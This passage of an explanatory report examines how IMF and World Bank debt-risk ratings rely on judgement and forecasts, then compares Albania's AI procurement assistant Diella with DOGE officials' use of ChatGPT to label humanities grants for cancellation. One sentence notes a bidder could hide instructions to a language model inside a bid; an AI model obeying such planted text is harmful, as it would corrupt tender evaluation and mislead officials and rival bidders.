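The forecast's ten-year length is also a choice. A commentary from Boston University says the framework has an "anti-investment bias". If a government borrows to teach six-year-olds, its debt rises immediately, but most of the pupils will start paying taxes after the forecast ends. A longer forecast would include more of the benefit, but it would be less reliable, and a minister could use it to justify almost any loan.

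### Grants, loans and false alarms

The rating affects whether a country receives grants or loans. The International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that serves the poorest countries, can give grants to countries at high risk of external debt distress if IDA is their only source of World Bank finance. Countries at lower risk generally get cheap loans. Other development banks also tie their lending to the ratings. When a country restructures its debt, the same analysis helps determine how much relief its creditors must provide.

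Cheng and colleagues note that bond investors demand higher interest when an analysis signals high risk. If staff lower the invented country's risk rating from high to moderate, it may lose access to grants but find it cheaper to borrow privately. A rating that is too harsh can stop a country from borrowing for a useful power station and direct scarce grants to a country that could have repaid a loan, while one that is too lenient can encourage loans that taxpayers will struggle to repay.

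The framework has produced many warnings. According to the IMF and World Bank, every country newly rated as in distress since 2018 had recently been rated at high risk. But more than a third of countries are at high risk in a given year, and only about 5 percent of those fall into distress within two years. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office counts 70 countries eligible for the IMF's cheap loans. If about 25 of them are at high risk, roughly one would fall into distress within two years.

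The institutions reply that a warning gives governments time to act. Among 16 high-risk countries whose first breaches were due within five years, 15 were carrying out reforms under an IMF programme. As with jailed defendants, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A warning that prevents a crisis appears in the statistics as a false alarm.

Someone still has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. The Finance for Development Lab's *The Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries* (2024) proposes estimating each country's probability of distress and treating the cut-off for a "high" probability as a policy decision. This would make the choice easier to see. A director could argue for raising the cut-off from, say, 15 to 20 percent, whereas few people could say what raising a debt-to-exports threshold from 180 to 190 percent would change.

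### Whether judgement improved the ratings

Evaluating their own work, the IMF and World Bank found that judgement had generally improved outcomes for countries that differ from the typical low-income country. But it had also produced more false alarms when staff used it to reflect long-term risks, because a danger eight years away led to the same "high risk" label as an imminent one.

Outside research is less favourable. Lang and Presbitero (2018), in *Room for discretion?*, used internal data on analyses from December 2006 to January 2015 to find cases where staff had overridden the mechanical rating. They concluded that political interests and bureaucratic incentives both influenced these overrides. Countries aligned with the institutions' major shareholders, the governments with the most votes, received better ratings than the rules implied.

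That does not prove that the overrides made the ratings less accurate. A country with powerful friends may be less likely to default because those friends would rescue it, and staff could have been right to consider this. But they should have stated that reason, so that readers could ask how dependable the friends were. The study also covers a period before the 2017 revision, which gave staff more detailed guidance on using judgement.

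Cheng and colleagues extended the research to 1,013 analyses published between 2005 and 2024. In their preliminary results, countries that voted with the United States at the United Nations, or received more American aid, had better ratings than expected from their economic conditions, while countries close to China had worse ones. The researchers compared ratings with economic data, so their results cannot show whether the difference came from overrides or from some earlier step. The worse ratings for countries close to China could also reflect reasonable caution about hidden debts, since governments that disclose little about their finances may prefer to borrow from China.

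Cheng and colleagues examined a 2010 reform that increased China's share of IMF votes by 2.3 percentage points and slightly reduced the American share. If votes caused the bias, it should have shrunk afterwards. The estimates for debt forecasts moved in that direction, but most were too imprecise to be conclusive.

### Optimism in the forecasts

An override is at least visible, but a team that wants a better rating for the invented country could instead forecast 15 percent more government revenue. Payments would then fall from 20 percent of revenue to 17.4 percent, below the threshold of 18, and the signal would no longer be high. The team would not have to override the model or explain a departure from it. A ban on overrides would not prevent this and might encourage it, just as Australia's ban may encourage aged-care assessors to exaggerate their clients' needs.

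Forecasts have been too optimistic in some respects. The IMF and World Bank judged their short- and medium-term forecasts fairly accurate, but cautioned that the pandemic makes this hard to assess. Over longer periods, they found some optimism about exports and revenue, which the framework compares with a country's payments. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier IMF study by Mooney and de Soyres, which found more optimism about richer countries in the group and those at moderate risk, mostly because staff expected healthier government budgets than the countries achieved. They also cite work by Gaudin and co-authors on 605 analyses, which found that forecasts for fragile states and countries in conflict were too pessimistic about deficits and external debt but too optimistic about growth.

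So the errors do not all favour borrowers. They do not all reflect politics either, since Cheng and colleagues found no consistent link between growth forecasts and closeness to the United States or China. Some of the optimism probably arises because the staff depend on governments for their figures, and a government negotiating a loan has to present a plan that looks workable.

### The reform approved in 2026

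The IMF's board reviewed a new version of the framework on 9 September 2026, and the World Bank approved it on 15 September, according to allAfrica's *Will Debt Reforms Unlock Africa's Job Potential?* (2026). Reuters' *IMF, World Bank move to strengthen debt rules for low-income nations* (2026) reports that the institutions expect to start using it in the second half of 2027. Until then, the thresholds in the table apply.

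The main change staff proposed in June is a mechanical signal for unsustainable debt. For each country at high risk or in distress, a model would estimate the probability that its debt is unsustainable and compare it with a cut-off. Staff would then use judgement to make the final assessment. They want this signal to produce fewer false alarms than the risk signals, because a false alarm could itself make debt unsustainable. If lenders see the word "unsustainable" and stop lending, a government that could have managed may be unable to replace its maturing loans. As with fraud scores, reducing false alarms normally means missing more real cases.

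The proposals would also divide high-risk ratings by when the danger is expected, which would address the false alarms about distant risks. New checks would flag unusually large increases in forecast exports or revenue, and staff would have to assess whether these were likely. The checks might flag the revenue forecast in the example, unless 15 percent was within the country's normal range. A long-term module would let staff estimate how spending on education or flood defences affects debt over a longer period. Staff could consider the module's results in the final rating, but the results would not change the mechanical signals.

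The IMF has a separate framework for countries that can borrow on international markets, mostly richer ones. It uses different models for the near, medium and long term, and staff combine the signals with judgement. They may conclude that debt is sustainable with high probability, sustainable but not with high probability, or unsustainable. The new framework for low-income countries will be closer to this one, partly so that a country moving between them does not get a different rating only because the method has changed.

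### Who answers for a wrong rating

Staff write each analysis, and according to Cheng and colleagues the executive boards of both institutions must approve it. The boards are therefore formally accountable for the ratings, and managers answer to them for the quality of the work. Cheng and colleagues add that the analyses are not directly linked to staff careers, so an official whose forecast fails badly may face no consequences.

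The obvious weakness of this arrangement is that the directors on the boards represent member governments, and the governments with the most votes are the ones whose interests appear to influence the ratings. A board is unlikely to punish staff for rating its largest shareholder's ally too leniently. Borrowing countries also have directors, but few votes. The IMF's founding treaty also protects it from lawsuits. Both institutions have independent evaluators. The World Bank's evaluators examined the framework in 2023 and called for stronger checks on forecasts, which the reform now includes. Such evaluations can improve the method, but they come too late to help a country that has already borrowed too much because of a lenient rating.

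The published reasons for each override are another way to hold staff to account. The boards could compare every override with what happened over the following years, as EU rules require banks to do with their own rating models, and publish the results by country. If overrides favouring large shareholders' allies proved wrong more often than others, the boards would have to explain why.

A country's rating affects IDA's financing terms, but each project still needs its own decision. Under its founding treaty, the 1960 Articles of Agreement, IDA may finance a project only if a committee has carefully studied the proposal and recommended it. The committee must include at least one member of IDA's technical staff and normally a nominee of the country where the project is located. The executive directors then usually make the final decision.

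The treaty does not mention AI, and this rule does not stop staff from using it to check a dam's projected costs or summarise an environmental study. But an AI system cannot replace the committee. The rule also gives the borrowing country a say before the money is committed, a say it does not have when staff rate its debt. The rule cannot ensure that members study the proposal themselves instead of signing a recommendation drafted by software.

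## Public spending entrusted to AI in Albania and the United States

IDA's treaty requires a committee of people to recommend each project. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, promised to take people out of decisions about public contracts and presented an AI system, Diella, as a cabinet member that would manage and award the contracts. Earlier that year, two US officials used ChatGPT to help choose which humanities grants to cancel, without telling the head of the agency that had awarded the grants.

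### What powers Diella received

Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant on Albania's website for public services. The country's information-society agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). *Albania Appoints AI 'Minister' Diella to Run Public Tenders* (Particle.news) reports that Rama said ministries would gradually hand over their procurement decisions to Diella.

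President Bajram Begaj's decree of 15 September did not include Diella among the 16 members of the new cabinet, according to the German broadcaster DW. Article 2 instead made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The prime minister's office still uses the title "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence" on a web page cited by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. Three days after the decree, Diella's speech to parliament described a modest role, "not here to replace people, but to help them", Fortune (2025) reported.

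Gazmend Bardhi, an opposition politician, called the plan potentially unconstitutional. The decree may have made that objection harder to bring to court, because the president had not formally appointed anyone a court could remove. The decree also kept a person accountable, since members of parliament can make Rama explain a bad contract or force him to resign. They could not have done either to Diella if it had actually become a minister.

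More than a year later, the government had not built the system that was supposed to handle tenders. In November 2026 Rama presented a plan to centralise procurement and said work on the new electronic system was ready to begin, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Under this plan, Diella would collect companies' records from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to. It would also oversee the technical specifications, the cost estimates and the evaluation of bids, though the government says people will keep making the decisions.

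The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, wants to bring AI into procurement by "autumn of next year", which probably means 2027 (the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*). So Diella has probably not awarded any contracts, and officials will presumably continue to sign them. Rama first promised a system that decides, but the plan is now for one that informs and recommends. He has also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

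### Whether a machine that cannot be bribed prevents corruption

Rama promised that Diella would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". The serious argument behind the slogan is that a program has none of the personal interests that can lead an official to take bribes, favour a cousin's company or give in to a minister's threats when evaluating bids. It can also apply the same formula to every bid and record how it scored each one.

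But a corrupt official can often choose the winner before anyone evaluates a bid. Suppose a city wants to build a road. Company A offers to do it for €10 million, and its plan scores 70 out of 100 for quality. Company B asks for €12 million and scores 95. The cheapest bid gets 100 points for price, and B gets 10/12 of that, or 83.3. If *w* is the weight of price in the total, the scores are

A: 100*w* + 70(1 − *w*)

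B: 83.3*w* + 95(1 − *w*)

| Weight of price | Company A | Company B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.0 | 89.2 | B |
| 60% | 88.0 | 88.0 | Tie |
| 70% | 91.0 | 86.8 | A |

An official who knows that company A is usually cheaper and company B usually better can pick the winner by setting the weight of price against quality before either company bids. A machine would then calculate the scores correctly, and its records would show nothing wrong. How much extra a city should pay for a better road is a political judgement, so a bribed official can always give a respectable reason for the weight they chose.

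Officials and companies can also rig a tender without changing the formula. An official can require experience that only one company has, or agree to a large price increase once work has started. Companies can decide among themselves whose turn it is to win. If a language model reads the bids, a company could hide instructions to the model in its bid.

Centralisation also makes control of the system more valuable. A corrupt official in one ministry can sell that ministry's contracts, while someone who controls a national system could influence contracts across all of government. Guarding one system may be easier than watching hundreds of officials, but only if its guards are honest.

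In Albania, the authorities are investigating the agency that built Diella for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). 24 Orë's *OCCRP* adds that the investigation also covers alleged cooperation with a criminal group. The allegations weaken Rama's argument, because a machine that cannot take bribes offers little protection if the people who maintain it can. However, they are unproven and do not show that anyone tampered with Diella. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes further and calls Diella a smokescreen for diverting public money, but an investigation of the agency could not by itself establish the government's motives.

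Rama says that Albanian procurement has improved a great deal. Contracts negotiated directly, without a public call for bids, fell from 31 percent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year. In 2025, 23 percent of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3 percent in the EU. If these figures are right, Albania made this progress without an AI minister. But the figures are based on the number of contracts rather than their value, so a motorway counts the same as an order of office chairs. A tender with two bidders also counts as competitive even if they have secretly agreed on the winner.

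AI may be more useful for detecting corruption than for awarding contracts. Rama's plan includes risk analysis, and a program that compares thousands of tenders might detect that two companies take turns winning or that a specification closely matches one company's brochure. The program could do this without any power over contracts, but it would need auditors or prosecutors who are independent of the government and willing to act on its warnings.

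### How ChatGPT came to sort humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and teaching. By law, a council reviews applications and advises the agency's chairperson, who decides. The NEH rarely cancelled grants. One senior official, Adam Wolfson, could remember only "a couple" of cases in roughly two decades.

In early 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to end their support for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut spending. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) later established from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony how DOGE chose which National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants to cancel.

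NEH staff first rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as "high", "medium", "low" or "not applicable", according to how closely it related to DEI and similar subjects. Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had previously worked in government or assessed humanities projects. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and put some of the results under the heading "Craziest Grants".

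Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "not applicable". He entered each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

The words "at all" set a very low threshold. Staff had judged how strong the connection to DEI was, but under Fox's question even the faintest connection counted as a yes. ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also answered yes for preserving recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, restoring a Dutch colonial house and building an exhibition around a whale skeleton. A clear definition of DEI would probably have prevented some of these answers. But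 Fox stood by others, including the yes for a documentary on Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, which he testified was "inherently related to DEI" because it was about marginalised women.

Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications, and the government could not name a case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning and kept the grant. They then gave the list to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, without telling him that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons.

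ChatGPT's answers may have changed the outcome for only a few grants. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 awarded under the previous president, Joe Biden, or fewer than 3 percent. A "no" from ChatGPT therefore gave a grant little protection. The court found that DOGE had cancelled 1,057 grants because it associated them with DEI, and others simply because the Biden administration had awarded them. For many grants, ChatGPT probably supplied a reason for a cancellation that DOGE would have made anyway.

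The cancelled grants were worth more than $100 million, according to Reader Supported News' *The DOGE-ing of the Humanities Is Being Reversed*, while DOGE claimed to have saved $163 million. Some recipients had made plans that depended on the money. One plaintiff said she had obtained leave from Howard University and passed up other fellowships because of her award.

### Who decided, and who signed

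On 1 April 2025 McDonald asked Fox to spare projects whose listed reasons showed no connection with DEI, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. DOGE staff wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's signature on them with his permission, and sent them from an email address outside the NEH. McDonald later testified that he "was the final decider", but he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not.

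One version of the letter said recipients' grants no longer served the agency's priorities. It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so a historian who wanted to object could not know that ChatGPT had given a one-line answer about her project.

These details came out only because recipients and scholarly associations sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents as a complete record of the decision, and none of them revealed that DOGE had used AI. After the court ordered a fuller search, the government handed over about 3,700 more, including material on ChatGPT.

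Giving McDonald real power would have saved some grants. He testified that digitising African-American newspapers and teaching about the Holocaust did not count as DEI, and he thought one of ChatGPT's reasons misdescribed the project. But he had wanted to "start afresh" with the agency's grants. He would probably have corrected obvious mistakes and still cancelled many projects because of their subject or because the previous administration had chosen them.

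### What the courts ruled

The judge, Colleen McMahon, temporarily blocked the cancellations in July 2025. The following month, a federal judge in Oregon ruled against the government in a separate case about funding for state humanities councils, according to OPB's *Federal judge sides with Oregon and federal councils* (2025).

In the final ruling, on 7 May 2026, McMahon declared the mass cancellation unlawful because Congress had given authority over the grants to the NEH's chairperson and none to DOGE. McMahon also found that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that they violated freedom of speech because DOGE had singled out projects for the views it thought they expressed.

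The government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Using an algorithm did not remove legal responsibility in this case, but the people affected needed a lawsuit to find out who was responsible.

The ruling does not stop agencies from using AI. If Fox had asked a colleague to read the descriptions and answer yes or no, the cancellations would have been unlawful for the same reasons. More accurate answers would not have made the cancellations lawful either. A better classifier might have spared the grants for the Roman laws and the whale skeleton, but DOGE would still have penalised the other recipients for their views.

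McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The White House said it expected to be "vindicated" as the case continued, but *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that by the end of June the NEH had offered to restore the grants. The ruling covers only grants that the NEH had already awarded, because McMahon had earlier dismissed complaints about staff cuts and the closure of NEH programmes.

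### A public face and a hidden step

Albania's government exaggerated the part that AI played in its decisions, while the US government concealed it.

| | Albania | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What the government told people | An AI minister would award contracts | The head of the NEH had cancelled the grants |
| What the AI did | Helped people use public services, while its role in tenders remained a plan | Labelled grants as DEI and wrote short reasons |
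| Who controlled the criteria | The government and its procurement officials | Two DOGE employees |
| Who was responsible | Rama, under the president's decree | The government, as a court ruled a year later |

Rama at least made a political judgement in public when he promoted Diella, and voters can remove him if they think it was a bad idea. Individual contracts will be a harder test. If an official approves the winner Diella recommends without reading the bids, Rama will still be responsible for the system, but nobody will have judged whether that company deserved the contract.

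Trump's orders against DEI were also a political judgement, and it was clear that he had made it. People took part at every stage, but nobody with power over the outcome judged the individual projects or considered whether ending one was worth abandoning half-finished work. NEH staff had rated the grants, but DOGE set many of their ratings aside. McDonald doubted some of the reasons but could not act on his doubts. Fox had the power to keep a grant but had not read the application.

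Both governments could require every award or cancellation letter to name the official who read the file and list the criteria and any AI output that official used. A losing bidder in Albania would then know whom to challenge. The American historian would have found these details in her letter instead of having to go to court for them.
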